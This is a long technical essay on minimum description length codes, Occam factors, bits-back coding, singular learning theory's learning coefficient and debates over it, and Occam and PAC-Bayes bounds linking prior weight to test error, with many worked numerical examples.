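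A mixture code is never longer than the two-part code with the same prior, because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term. With the nine biases and 50 heads, the two-part code takes 103.2 bits and the mixture takes 102.8. The two-part code has nine codewords for each sequence, one for each bias, but the sender uses only the shortest.

The normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code has the same extra length on every sequence. Its construction starts with the probability each sequence has under its own best bias. For 100 tosses, these numbers add up to 13.2, so by Kraft's inequality no code can match the best bias in hindsight on every sequence. Dividing them all by 13.2 gives a probability distribution whose code is always log₂ 13.2, or 3.7 bits, longer than the hindsight length. Shtarkov proved in 1987 that no code has a smaller worst-case extra length, because any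 other distribution gives some sequence less probability and therefore a longer code. Grünwald interprets the sum as roughly the number of distributions in the model that we can tell apart using the data, which would be about 13 biases for 100 tosses.

In the prequential code, the sender transmits one toss at a time, using a probability estimated from the earlier tosses, which the receiver can also compute. The observed frequency is a bad estimate, because after two tails it gives heads a probability of 0, and then no finite codeword exists for a head. Laplace's rule, which fails on the sequence 010101…, avoids this by adding an imaginary head and an imaginary tail to the counts. For two heads and then a tail, it gives 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, as does the uniform mixture. The two assign the same probability to every sequence, so they are the same code. Adding half a head and half a tail instead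 gives a code very close to NML.

| Bits needed for 100 tosses | 50 heads | 60 heads | 70 heads | 100 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Best bias, known in hindsight | 100.0 | 97.1 | 88.1 | 0.0 |
| Two-part code with nine biases | 103.2 | 100.3 | 91.3 | 18.4 |
| Uniform mixture, or Laplace's rule | 103.0 | 100.1 | 91.3 | 6.7 |
| Prequential code with half a head and half a tail | 103.7 | 100.7 | 91.8 | 4.1 |
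| NML | 103.7 | 100.8 | 91.9 | 3.7 |

Suppose the fair coin and the coin of unknown bias start with equal probability, and the second uses the uniform mixture. If 50 of 100 flips are heads, the odds are about 8 to 1 in favour of the fair coin. At 60 heads they are nearly even, and at 70 they are about 430 to 1 in favour of an unknown bias. The mixture code becomes shorter than the fair-coin code at 61 heads, and the NML code does at 62. The flexible model includes the fair coin, but it gives balanced data a lower probability because it assigns more probability to lopsided sequences that a fair coin almost never produces.

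The prequential code offers another explanation. Its length is the total log loss of its predictions, each made from earlier tosses only. A flexible model therefore can't reduce its loss on a toss by fitting that toss afterward, and its poor early predictions, made before it has learned the bias, add to the code's length.

### The Occam factor

In all three of the less extreme cases, the uniform mixture needs about three bits more than the best bias in hindsight. The figure comes from the shape of the integral that defines the mixture. In general, the probability that a model gives to data D, averaged over its prior w, is its marginal likelihood:

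P(D) = ∫ P(D | θ) w(θ) dθ.

Suppose the prior is uniform over a range of width W, so that its density is 1/W. Suppose also that the likelihood has one narrow peak, at the best parameter θ̂, with an effective width of ω. The integral is then roughly the height of the peak times its width times the density:

P(D) ≈ P(D | θ̂) × ω/W.

The physicist David MacKay called ω/W, the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior, the Occam factor. Having to find the parameter adds −log₂(ω/W) bits to the code length.

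We can calculate ω with Laplace's approximation, which replaces the logarithm of the likelihood near its peak with a parabola. If the parabola's curvature is c, the effective width is √(2π/c). For a coin, c = n / (θ̂(1 − θ̂)). With 50 heads in 100 tosses, the curvature is 400 and the width is 0.125, so the penalty is 3.0 bits, compared with an exact figure of 3.007.

With d parameters, ω becomes a volume, and the curvatures form a d × d matrix H, called the Hessian. The volume of the peak is (2π)^(d/2) / √det H. Each curvature grows in proportion to n, the number of examples, so the determinant grows like nᵈ and the volume shrinks like n^(−d/2). Taking logarithms gives

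−log₂ P(D) ≈ −log₂ P(D | θ̂) + (d/2) log₂ n + terms that stop growing.

*Bayesian Double Descent* (Polson and Sokolov, 2025) derives the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing models, in this way. Each time the amount of data quadruples, the penalty for each parameter rises by one bit, because the data determine the parameter twice as precisely. The gain from a better fit grows much faster than the penalty. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, a code using the best bias is 29 bits shorter over 1,000 tosses than the fair-coin code, while the penalty is only 4.7 bits.

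Grünwald and Roos state that all four codes have this same leading penalty for sufficiently regular models. One condition is that the best parameter stays away from the edge of its range. With 100 heads out of 100, the best bias is exactly 1 and the likelihood has no rounded peak. The uniform mixture's penalty is then log₂ 101 bits, about twice what the formula gives.

The terms that stop growing can also decide a comparison on small samples. Grünwald compares two laws from psychology that relate the physical strength of a stimulus to its perceived strength. Both have two parameters, but Stevens' power law can fit more patterns than Fechner's logarithmic law, so it has the larger NML penalty. Roos notes in *Minimum Description Length Principle* that modern versions of MDL go well beyond counting parameters.

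### Parameters that the data leave free

Laplace's approximation assumes that the best parameter setting is isolated, so that moving away from it in any direction makes the fit worse. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that classical MDL makes this assumption by requiring each distribution to have only one parameter setting, and that neural networks violate it.

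The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b. The data can determine only the product ab. If the best product is 6, then a = 2 and b = 3 fit as well as a = 1 and b = 6. The best settings form a curve, and the curvature along it is zero, so the determinant of H is also zero. The formula then gives the peak an infinite volume, which is impossible when the prior covers a limited region. Counting parameters doesn't help either. With a million examples, the penalty is 19.9 bits for two parameters, but 10.0 bits for the same functions written with a single parameter c = ab. The second figure is closer to the real penalty because the volume of good settings shrinks in only one direction with more data, across the curve.

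The Occam factor itself handles this correctly. If the data don't constrain a parameter, its posterior is as wide as its prior, so the ratio is 1 and the parameter adds zero bits. This is the continuous version of the free bits in the four-bit model. The mistake is to add (1/2) log₂ n bits for every parameter, whether or not the data constrain it. Singular learning theory replaces d/2 with the learning coefficient λ, which counts only the directions that matter. Another reason to distrust the count for large networks is that Grünwald reports the expansion is generally valid only if d is much smaller than n, and networks often have more parameters than examples.

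Polson and Sokolov illustrate what can happen beyond that point by fitting polynomials of degree 1 to 50 to 20 noisy points from a sine curve. The error on new points is low at degree 5 and peaks near degree 20, where the polynomial first passes through every point. It falls again at higher degrees, as the fitting method chooses the smallest coefficients that match the points. They argue that this second fall is compatible with a Bayesian preference for simpler models, because the result depends on both the number of coefficients and the prior over them.

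### Getting bits back

Hinton and van Camp's 1993 bits-back argument makes the link between parameter volume and code length exact. A two-part code for a network transmits a parameter setting and then the data. If many settings would do equally well, the sender can choose freely among them and use the choice to encode a second message.

In the four-bit model, sending a setting takes four bits. To transmit the all-zero function, the sender can set s = 0 and fill a, b and c with three bits of another message. The receiver sees that s = 0, recognises the function and reads the other message from the remaining bits. Three of the four bits carry the other message, so the function uses only one. A ninth setting also gives the all-zero function, and choosing among all nine can carry log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of the other message on average. The function then uses a net 4 − log₂ 9 = −log₂(9/16) ≈ 0.83 bits.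 Only one setting gives the function 0, 1, 1, so the sender can't fit in any of the other message and the function uses all four bits.

The same calculation works for data. If the first input's label is 0, 12 of the 16 settings fit. Sending one of them takes four bits, but the receiver recovers 3.58 bits from the choice among the 12, so the label uses a net 0.42 bits, or −log₂(12/16).

For a model that gives probabilities, the sender draws a setting θ from some distribution Q, which the receiver can reconstruct after decoding the data. In bits, the net cost is

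−log₂ P(θ) − log₂ P(D | θ) + log₂ Q(θ).

The first term is the number of bits that encode the setting, the second is the number that encode the data given the setting, and the third accounts for the bits recovered. If Q is the posterior, Bayes' rule makes Q(θ) equal to P(θ) P(D | θ) / P(D), and the expression reduces to −log₂ P(D), whichever setting the sender draws. The bits-back code is then exactly as long as the mixture code. If Q is any other distribution, the average code length is greater. Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for most networks, so Hinton and van Camp used a simpler Q and trained the network to minimise the resulting average code length.

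A weight that can vary without harming the fit therefore needs few bits. Suppose a weight has 2²⁰ equally spaced possible values between 0 and 1. Sending one of them takes 20 bits. If every value in an interval of width 1/8 works equally well, the choice among them recovers 17 bits, leaving a net length of three bits. If the interval has a width of 1/1,024, the net length is ten bits. Doubling the number of possible values adds one bit to both the bits sent and the bits recovered, so the net length doesn't depend on the precision of the grid.

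Grünwald and Roos connect this to flat minima, regions of parameter space where the loss is low and changes little. In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber observed that the weights at a flat minimum can be stated less precisely than those at a sharp one. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) recounts that in 2018 Smith and Le used the width of the minimum that SGD found to approximate the marginal likelihood, then used that approximation to estimate the best batch size for training.

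The net code length of a function is therefore minus the logarithm of its volume. This holds for any parameterisation, including the altered four-bit model, so bits-back coding measures a function's length only relative to the architecture.

### Limits and replies

The same limit applies to every MDL code. The 100-bit sequence 0101… has 50 ones, so the uniform mixture over coins needs 103.0 bits, more than listing the sequence outright. A model in which the probability of each bit depends on the previous bit, with a uniform prior on each of the two unknown probabilities, needs only 12.3 bits. Neither model would compress the binary digits of π, although a short program prints them. K is at most the MDL code length plus the bits needed to specify the decoder and how many bits to print, but it can be far smaller than the MDL code length.

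Grünwald accepts this drawback to get a method people can use, because K is uncomputable and, on small samples, depends heavily on the choice of programming language. With MDL, a statistician can at least choose a family of models that suits the problem.

Another criticism is that the marginal likelihood can be a poor guide to prediction. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, 2022) shows that marginal likelihood and generalisation can be negatively correlated. Using the marginal likelihood to tune a model's settings can lead to underfitting as well as overfitting.

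The Occam factor shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 measurements, each with noise of standard deviation 1, have an average of 0.35. One model fixes the true mean at 0, and a second estimates it from the data, which shortens the code for the data by 8.8 bits. If the prior on the mean is uniform over a range of width 10, the Occam factor adds 5.3 bits, so the second model gives the shorter total code. If the range has width 10,000, the Occam factor adds 15.3 bits, and the first model gives the shorter total code. Yet the second model's predictions for the next measurement are practically the same with either prior, and they are very probably better than the first model's.

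The marginal likelihood measures how well a model, starting from its prior, predicts all the data, including the first few examples. Someone who plans to use a model after training cares only about the later predictions. Lotfi's partial remedy, the conditional marginal likelihood, lets the model learn from some of the data and scores it on the rest. In the example, ten measurements make the two priors almost equivalent, so they would score nearly the same on the other 90. Lotfi finds that this version agrees better with generalisation.

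A more serious problem arises when no model in the family is true. Rissanen intended MDL for this situation, since a code length is meaningful whether or not any model generated the data. But Grünwald and Roos describe cases in which MDL and Bayesian inference keep choosing a bad model no matter how much data there is, even though a better one is available. The first examples were artificial and involved infinitely many models. In 2017, Grünwald and van Ommen found the same failure in ordinary linear regression. With a finite list of models, both methods eventually choose the best one, but they may choose very bad ones even on fairly large samples.

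The guarantees fail because they depend on a property of the true distribution. If P generated the data, the probability that the code for another fixed distribution is at least k bits shorter than P's code is at most 2^(−k), so a wrong model rarely gains much of an advantage by luck. When the true distribution is not among the candidates, this bound doesn't apply to the closest available one, and others can repeatedly beat it by a wide margin. The bounds on total code length still hold, since they cover every sequence, but a short code no longer ensures a good choice of model.

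To fix this, Grünwald and van Ommen raise every likelihood to a power η, usually below 1, before applying Bayes' rule. Each example then counts as only a fraction of one, so the posterior concentrates more slowly. A small enough η restores a version of the missing protection. Standard Bayesian inference cannot learn η from the data, so they provide a separate algorithm, the Safe Bayesian, to choose it.

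## Proofs about parameter volume: singular learning theory

The Occam factor handles unused parameters correctly, but Laplace's approximation gives an infinite volume when the best settings form a curve. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe began publishing in 1999, instead starts from the rate at which the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks as the standard for "nearly optimal" becomes stricter.

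### How fast the volume shrinks

Let L(w) be the average log loss of the setting w on new data, and let w₀ be a setting where this loss is lowest. For a tolerance ε, V(ε) is the prior probability of all the settings with L(w) − L(w₀) ≤ ε. Suppose that L is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. Then for small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive fraction, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A smaller λ means that more volume remains as ε shrinks. A larger m has the same effect, but a weaker one. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, express λ as a code length: when m is 1, halving an already small tolerance takes λ more bits to specify the setting. The formulas that follow use natural logarithms, so one unit of loss is about 1.44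 bits.

Two losses, each with two parameters, show the difference. Each parameter has a uniform prior from −1 to 1, so the settings fill a square. The loss w₁² + w₂² is a round bowl with one best setting, the centre. The loss (w₁w₂)² is zero wherever either parameter is zero, so its best settings form a cross.

| Tolerance ε | Share of the square, bowl | Share of the square, cross | Cross ÷ bowl |
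|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0079 | 0.33 | 42 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 | 0.056 | about 700 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000008 | 0.0079 | about 10,000 |

In the bowl, the good settings fill a disc of radius √ε. Its area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

In the cross, a setting is good if |w₁w₂| is at most √ε. If the best settings formed a single line, the good ones would fill a strip of constant width proportional to √ε, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1. With two crossing lines, the strip around each line widens towards the centre, because a smaller w₁ allows a larger w₂. At twice the distance from the centre, the strip is half as wide. The stretch from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore has the same area as the stretch from 0.2 to 0.4, which is twice as long and half as wide. The number of such stretches between the centre and the edge grows with log(1/ε). The exact share is √ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and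 m = 2.

The network that multiplies its input by a and then by b can have either shape, depending on the correct product. If the correct product is 6, the best settings form a curve with no crossing, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. If the correct product is 0, the loss is the same as in the cross example, up to a constant factor. The zero function therefore has more volume than multiplication by 6, by a factor that grows with log(1/ε).

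Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, lists simple rules for losses built from separate parameters. The sum of two losses is small only if both are small, so their learning coefficients add up. The product can be small when only one of them is, so it takes the smaller coefficient. The term w² has a coefficient of 1/2, so the bowl has 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and the cross has 1/2. The term w⁴ is flatter near zero and has a coefficient of 1/4. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ therefore has λ = 1/4, and at a tolerance of 0.0001 its good settings cover 19 per cent of the square.

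For other losses, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees a change of variables that turns the loss into a product of even powers near every best setting. If a new variable u appears in the loss as u²ᵏ and in the volume element as |u|ʰ, it contributes (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest such number is λ, and m is the largest number of variables that share it at one place. For the bowl, substituting w₂ = w₁u turns the loss into w₁²(1 + u²) and multiplies the volume element by |w₁|, so k = 1, h = 1 and λ = 1. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, works through a small neural network with three parameters and the loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Its λ is 3/4, half what the parameter count would suggest.

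### The free energy formula

The free energy Fₙ is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood of n examples, so it is also the length of the Bayesian mixture code. Watanabe proved that

Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability,

where Lₙ(w₀) is the average loss of the best setting on the n examples.

The penalty comes from V(ε). If a setting's average loss is K above the minimum, its likelihood is about e^(−nK) times that of the best setting. This factor is close to 1 when K is much smaller than 1/n and close to 0 when K is much larger, so the marginal likelihood is roughly the likelihood of the best setting times V(1/n). Minus the logarithm of V(1/n) is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant. The hard part of the proof is showing that random differences between the average loss on the sample and L(w) change only the remainder.

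The Bayesian information criterion has (d/2) log n in place of these two terms. For 10,000 examples and two parameters, that is 9.2, which is right for the bowl. For the cross, the two terms give 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4. Watanabe shows that λ equals d/2 when there is one best setting and both the prior and the curvature in every direction are positive there. If the determinant of the Hessian is zero at some best setting where the prior is positive, λ is smaller than d/2. But with Jeffreys' prior, a standard default in statistics that is zero at the singular settings, λ is at least d/2.

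Since λ depends on the unknown true distribution, we usually cannot calculate it directly from data. Watanabe's 2012 paper estimates the free energy without knowing λ by raising every likelihood to the power 1/log n, drawing settings from the resulting posterior, and averaging their total loss on the data. This average differs from the free energy only by terms that grow more slowly than log n. Lau and colleagues sample only near one trained setting to estimate its local learning coefficient, and Urdshals and colleagues do the same for language models. The term λ log n also appears in Troiani and Murfet's upper bound on program length.

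The formula also gives the error on new data. After n examples, the Bayesian prediction for the next one averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior. Its expected log loss is the expected increase in free energy from n to n + 1 examples. If some setting reproduces the true distribution exactly (the realisable case), the first term adds only the unavoidable loss from randomness in the data. The second term adds λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, so the expected generalisation error, meaning the loss beyond the unavoidable part, is about λ/n.

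For example, a network with 1,000 parameters and λ = 50 has an expected error of 0.0005 after 100,000 examples, while a regular model with as many parameters would have an expected error of 0.005. So a model with many parameters can generalise as though it had few, provided λ is small for the true distribution. The result applies to predictions averaged over the whole posterior. The expected error of a single parameter setting drawn from the posterior also depends on the singular fluctuation, which measures how much the log likelihood of an example varies across the posterior.

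### When the data outweigh volume

We can apply the formula to separate regions of parameter space. Each region has its own lowest loss and its own λ, and its share of the posterior is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. Suppose one region's λ is 20 smaller than another's, but its lowest loss is 0.01 higher per example. If we leave out the smaller terms, the log odds in favour of the simpler region are 20 log n − 0.01n.

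| Examples | Advantage from volume, 20 log n | Disadvantage from fit, 0.01n | Log odds for the simpler region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 152 | 20 | 132 |
| 10,000 | 184 | 100 | 84 |
| 19,000 | 197 | 190 | 7 |
| 21,000 | 199 | 210 | −11 |
| 40,000 | 212 | 400 | −188 |

The simpler region holds more of the posterior until about 19,800 examples. The change is abrupt, with odds of over 1,000 to 1 for the simpler region at 19,000 examples and over 50,000 to 1 against it at 21,000. The switch happens because the simpler region's advantage from volume grows with the logarithm of the number of examples, while its disadvantage from fit grows in proportion to the number. The prior has little effect on the timing, since making it 150 times denser in the simpler region delays the switch by fewer than 600 examples.

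Watanabe notes that the region with the most posterior weight is not always the one that predicts best. If the better-fitting region contains the true distribution, its larger λ makes its expected error 20/n higher than the simpler region's, but it avoids the simpler region's loss of 0.01. Past 2,000 examples, the better-fitting region alone therefore predicts better than the simpler one. Yet at 10,000 examples, the posterior odds against it are still more than 10³⁶ to 1. Lotfi's criticism of the marginal likelihood applies here too, because the simpler region did better on the early examples and loses that lead only gradually.

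If two regions fit the data equally well, the one with the smaller λ eventually gets more weight as the number of examples, n, grows. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) states that, up to logarithmic factors, the odds in its favour grow as n raised to the difference in λ, and that the prior enters only as a constant factor. That constant can still matter for a long time. If the region with the larger λ has 1,000 times the constant and the difference in λ is 1/2, the odds in its favour are 1,000/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so it has more weight until n reaches a million. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) distinguishes this type of switch, in which λ falls while the loss stays the same, from the usual one, in which the loss falls and λ rises.

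### A switch in a small network

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, predicted a switch and then observed it. Their network compresses six numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct the original six. Only one of the six is nonzero in each example. Each input has two weights, which we can draw as an arrow in the plane, and each output has an adjustable offset called a bias, so the network has 18 parameters.

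In one solution, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and the network ignores the sixth input. In another, six arrows form a regular hexagon. The hexagon has the lower loss, 0.04819 against 0.06874. Rotating all its arrows together leaves the outputs unchanged, so the data fix 17 of the 18 directions in parameter space, and λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary within limits, which frees three more directions, so λ = 14/2 = 7.

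The pentagon therefore has the advantage on small datasets. The prior adds to this advantage because it favours parameters near zero, and the hexagon needs longer arrows and larger biases. Chen and colleagues estimate the prior's contribution to the log odds at 2.75, and the switch should occur when

0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.75,

which gives n = 601. Without the prior's contribution it would be about 445, so on datasets this small the constant terms matter. The researchers then drew samples from the posterior, using ten datasets of each size, and found that the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. Below 400 examples, they could no longer classify the samples reliably.

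This is good evidence that the formula can work with only a few hundred examples, though the network had just 18 parameters and its solutions were known. It does not show that gradient descent makes the same switch, and Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest that the two regions may be too far apart or separated by settings with high loss. SGD did move between several other solutions, each time to a lower loss and a higher estimated λ. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) suggests that loss and λ together also guide SGD, through a principle not yet identified. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) also calls the link to SGD a conjecture.

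### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, that the parameters lie in a bounded region, and that the loss is analytic. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, violate the last assumption because their loss has kinks, although smooth units can closely approximate ReLU units.

A less obvious condition concerns random variation in the data. For each nearly optimal setting, the squared difference between its loss and the best setting's loss on the same example must average at most a constant times the average difference. Watanabe shows that this holds if the model is regular or can express the true distribution. It can fail for a singular model that cannot express the true distribution, which is probably the normal situation for a neural network trained on real data. When the condition fails,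 the free energy follows a different formula.

The theorem also keeps the model fixed while n grows without limit. Watanabe remarks that even a huge dataset is far from infinite for a deep network. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that in a model with many parameters, the approximation error at a realistic n may be very large, perhaps exponentially large in the number of parameters. It also objects that the limit depends on the singularity being exact.

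The cross shows the problem of exactness. If we add 0.000001 · (w₁² + w₂²) to its loss, the centre becomes the only best setting, and for small enough tolerances V(ε) shrinks as it does for a bowl, so λ = 1. But at a tolerance of 0.0001, which corresponds to 10,000 examples, the good settings still cover at least 5.5 per cent of the square, almost as much as before. A learner with 10,000 examples would therefore behave as if λ were 1/2, so the true value of 1 would be the wrong one to use for it.

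Skalse raises a related doubt about the claim that the most singular settings end up dominating the posterior. In the cross, the most singular setting is the centre. The middle square, where both parameters are between −0.1 and 0.1, is 1 per cent of the whole. It contains 18 per cent of the good settings at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, 42 per cent at 10⁻⁶, and 69 per cent at 10⁻¹², which corresponds to a trillion examples. The share does tend to 100 per cent, by the theorem, but a learner would need an unrealistic amount of data to get close.

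Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who worked on the pentagon experiment, accepts that the limit may be the wrong one for deep learning. Murfet regards this as an empirical question and says the formula has so far worked surprisingly well on small datasets.

### Does the theory explain generalisation?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse mainly objects that the theory leaves out what determines which functions a learner favours. This bias comes from the prior and the parameter-function map, but the theorems hold for almost any choice of either. They show that regions with a small λ get the most weight, without identifying the functions those regions compute. Skalse calls the error of λ/n "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand" because it is low only if the learner's bias suits the problem.

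The post illustrates this with a 15-parameter model that computes polynomials up to degree four. The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. The only training example is the point (1, 1), which both x² and x⁴ fit. Skalse argues that x⁴ has a smaller λ than x², because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged, so the learner favours the more complex function.

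The rules for sums and products do not support this. If new inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ whether or not its true value is zero, so λ is 5/2 for both functions. The functions differ only in their multiplicity m. A zero coefficient raises m by one less than the number of parameters in its product, which gives m = 9 for x² and m = 7 for x⁴. The simpler function therefore has slightly more volume in the limit.

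However, it is easy to build a model that does what Skalse wanted. Suppose a single parameter θ between 0 and 1 gives the function x⁴ + θ²(1 − x⁴). Every value of θ fits the point (1, 1). At θ = 0 the function is x⁴, and at θ = 1 it is the constant 1. Near θ = 0 the squared error relative to x⁴ grows like θ⁴, so λ = 1/4 for x⁴, whereas λ = 1/2 for the constant. If x is uniform between 0 and 1 and we allow a mean squared error of 0.0001, x⁴ gets 11 per cent of the prior and the constant gets 0.6 per cent. The theorems apply to this model too, so they cannot by themselves imply a preference for simple functions.

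*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* replies that λ is a function of the true distribution, the prior and the parameter-function map, so the theory does not ignore the map. The polynomial example depends on this, since Skalse changes λ by choosing an unusual map. The reply is correct, but it answers a different complaint. The theory gives the consequences of a given λ, but finding out which functions have a small λ in a particular architecture requires studying that architecture.

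In a comment on *my criticism of singular learning theory*, Murfet separates two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than examples can generalise at all, when the Bayesian information criterion would penalise it so heavily. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering this, since λ can be far below d/2. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people train them on. Murfet says the theory reduces this question to why λ is small for neural networks on natural data, but does not answer it. Skalse agrees with this division and calls it exactly the point of the criticism, adding that the first question was never very mysterious, because an ideal Bayesian would give some prior probability to every computable hypothesis, so the number of parameters should not matter much.

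Skalse also argues that a theorem about infinite data adds little, because classical learning theory already guarantees that a learner with enough examples will find nearly the best function it can express. Those guarantees use the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labelings a set of functions can produce. Foré points out that λ is more specific. The VC dimension depends only on the set of functions and bounds the worst case, whereas λ also depends on the truth and the prior and describes the average case. Two functions in the same network can therefore have different expected errors.

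Murfet also warns against reading λ as the size of a region. The total prior mass of a region affects only the constant term, as in the example with 1,000 times the constant. λ measures how much more precisely we have to specify the parameters to reduce an already small error. It depends on the particular model, whereas K does not depend on any network. Murfet expects λ and K to be related but not the same.

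Murfet's distinction matters for the explanation from volume because drawing random networks and counting functions measures volume at a coarse tolerance, while the theorem describes how volume shrinks as the tolerance gets finer. A function could have both a large volume and a large λ, so evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other.

Another commenter sketches an argument linking λ to simplicity in real networks. Suppose a network with three hidden units generated the data and the learner has four. The learner can switch off the spare unit, which leaves its incoming weights free, or split one unit's output between two identical units. If the data came from a network with four units, the learner would have none of this freedom. λ is therefore smaller when a narrower network could have generated the data. Liam Carroll, who wrote an introduction to the theory, likewise calls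 the polynomial example pathological and expects λ and K to be reasonably correlated in practice.

Skalse accepts both of Carroll's points, but replies that the argument about spare units works only if the inductive biases of neural networks match the world. The commenter answers that it requires only that small networks describe the world better than large ones do. That is still an assumption about the data, and it doesn't follow from Watanabe's theorems.

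## Proofs that link prior weight to test error

Watanabe's formulas hold as the amount of data goes to infinity, but a more elementary argument works for any number of examples. A function that mislabels a tenth of all inputs will probably not match a hundred random examples, so most bad functions are ruled out quickly. If there are enough bad functions, though, some will match by luck. Prior weight reduces this problem. The weights add up to at most 1, so only a few functions can have much weight, and if one of those few fits the data, it probably didn't do so by luck.

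### The Occam bound

Suppose we give every function h a weight P(h) before seeing any data, and then draw n examples independently from one source.

1. A function with test error L on this source matches all n examples with probability (1 − L)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nL).
2. Let δ be the risk of failure that we accept. Set a limit for each function, ε(h) = (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / n.
3. If the test error of h is above its limit, h matches the data with probability at most e^(−n·ε(h)), which equals δ · P(h).
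4. The weights add up to at most 1, so the probability that any function above its limit matches the data is at most δ.

With confidence 1 − δ, every function that fits all the training data therefore satisfies

test error ≤ (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / n.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, credit this kind of guarantee to a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues. Suppose a function has a 200-bit description, so its weight is 2⁻²⁰⁰ and ln 1/P(h) is 138.6. For 99 per cent confidence, ln 1/δ is 4.6. If the function fits 10,000 examples, its test error is at most 143.2/10,000, or about 1.4 per cent. Reducing the risk of failure to one in a million raises the bound only to 1.5 per cent. The bound covers all fitting functions at once, so it applies whether SGD or some other method found this one.

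The proof doesn't assume that solutions with more weight are simpler. Suppose the altered four-bit model is enlarged to a table of a million entries, where s = 0 produces a fixed, patternless string with a weight of about one half. If that string matches 1,000 random examples, its test error is at most 0.5 per cent, the same guarantee that the all-zero table gets in the original model. The proof requires only that we choose the weights before seeing the data, as with an MDL code.

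The bound is useful only if a function with large weight fits the examples, and only the true function is certain to fit. A learner that chooses the fitting function with the most weight (the MAP estimate) therefore chooses one with at least as much weight as the true function. This guarantees a low test error in advance if the true function has a large weight, but may guarantee nothing if that weight is small. For example, with equal weights on all 2¹²⁸ tables for seven binary inputs, the bound doesn't fall to 50 per cent until there are 187 random examples, although only 128 different inputs exist.

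Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the problem with functions on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, using arithmetic that wraps around at 19. Suppose we observe that a function maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. Both x and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fit. The first is one of 361 functions of the form ax + b, and the second is one of 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Spreading the prior evenly over either family gives each member a weight of 1/361, so the bound is the same for both. But if the true function is x, the second family usually has no member that fits a sample of three or more points, and the reverse holds if the true function is the cubic.

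The bound also gets weaker when the function makes some training errors. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, give the standard version, in which test error exceeds training error by at most

√((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n).

For the 200-bit function and 10,000 examples, that is 8.5 percentage points. Reducing it to 1.4 points would take about 350,000 examples, because the random variation in a sample's error rate shrinks only as 1/√n.

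### From one function to a region

With continuous parameters, a single setting has no volume, so the Occam bound does not apply to it directly. PAC-Bayes bounds, which McAllester introduced in 1999, apply to a learner that draws its setting at random from a distribution Q. They replace ln 1/P(h) with the relative entropy of Q to the prior P, which is the average of ln(Q/P) over Q. If the labels contain no errors and Q is the posterior, then Q/P is 1/P(S) on every setting that fits the data, where P(S) is again the volume of those settings. The relative entropy is then ln 1/P(S).

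For this case the proof is short. Give a setting with test error L a score of 1/(1 − L)ⁿ if it matches all n examples, and 0 if it doesn't. It matches with probability (1 − L)ⁿ, so its average score over possible datasets is at most 1. Averaging over the prior as well leaves this unchanged. A non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, so with confidence 1 − δ the prior average of the score is at most 1/δ. Only the fitting settings score above 0, and they have volume P(S), so their own average score is at most 1/(δ · P(S)). Each of these scores is at least e^(nL), and the average of e^(nL) is at least e raised to n times the average L. Taking logarithms gives

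average test error ≤ (ln 1/P(S) + ln 1/δ) / n.

This bound has the same form as the Occam bound, but it uses the volume of the whole region that fits the data instead of one function's weight. Suppose 2¹⁰⁰ functions fit the data, each with weight 2⁻³⁰⁰. With 10,000 examples, the Occam bound on the error of any one of them is 2.1 per cent. Their total weight is 2⁻²⁰⁰, so the bound on their average error is 1.4 per cent.

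The quantity −log₂ P(S) is also the length of the training labels under the bits-back code, so a model that compresses 10,000 labels to 200 bits gets the same bound of 1.4 per cent. The true function always fits the training labels, so P(S) is at least that function's prior mass p. The bound therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/n once n is large compared with ln 1/p.

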